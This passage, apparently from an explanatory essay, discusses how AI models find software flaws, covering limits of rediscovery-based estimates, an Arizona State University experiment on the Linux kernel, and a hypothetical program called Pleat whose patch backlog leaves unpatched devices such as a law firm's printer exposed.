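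The fish method also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently, and neither is true here. Stenberg says curl gets duplicates because several people run the same tools, and such tools tend to find the same obvious mistakes. The teams that found the PHP flaws may also have used the same tools. A high rate of rediscovery shows that the flaws today's tools find easily are running low, but there could still be plenty of harder ones.

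An experiment at Arizona State University suggests that many flaws can remain after a tool stops finding new ones. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students searched the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found around 300 flaws, compared with the 479 that the *Washington Post* had reported for Mythos. They thought Mythos owed its advantage to the workflows around it, so they gave their models similar ones and found about 600. After training the models on the properties of known flaws, they found about 1,000. Like Anthropic, the team then could not write reports fast enough to keep up.

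Anscombe, who describes the experiment, still hopes for a peak followed by calmer times, though he admits his optimism may be misplaced. His hope depends on developers checking their programs with the best available models before release. Suppose Pleat has 20 flaws that current models can find, its maintainers fix five a month, and their new code adds one a month. The backlog would be gone in five months. After that, a thief with the same models would have to find each new flaw between its release and the maintainers' next search. If the maintainers searched before every release, the thief would have no flaws left to find. A better model would reveal a new set of flaws, and the process would start again.

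All of this applies to the latest version of Pleat. The law firm's printer would still contain all 20 flaws until someone updated it, and a list of those flaws would be public. If the printer's manufacturer had gone out of business, the flaws would remain for as long as the firm kept the printer.
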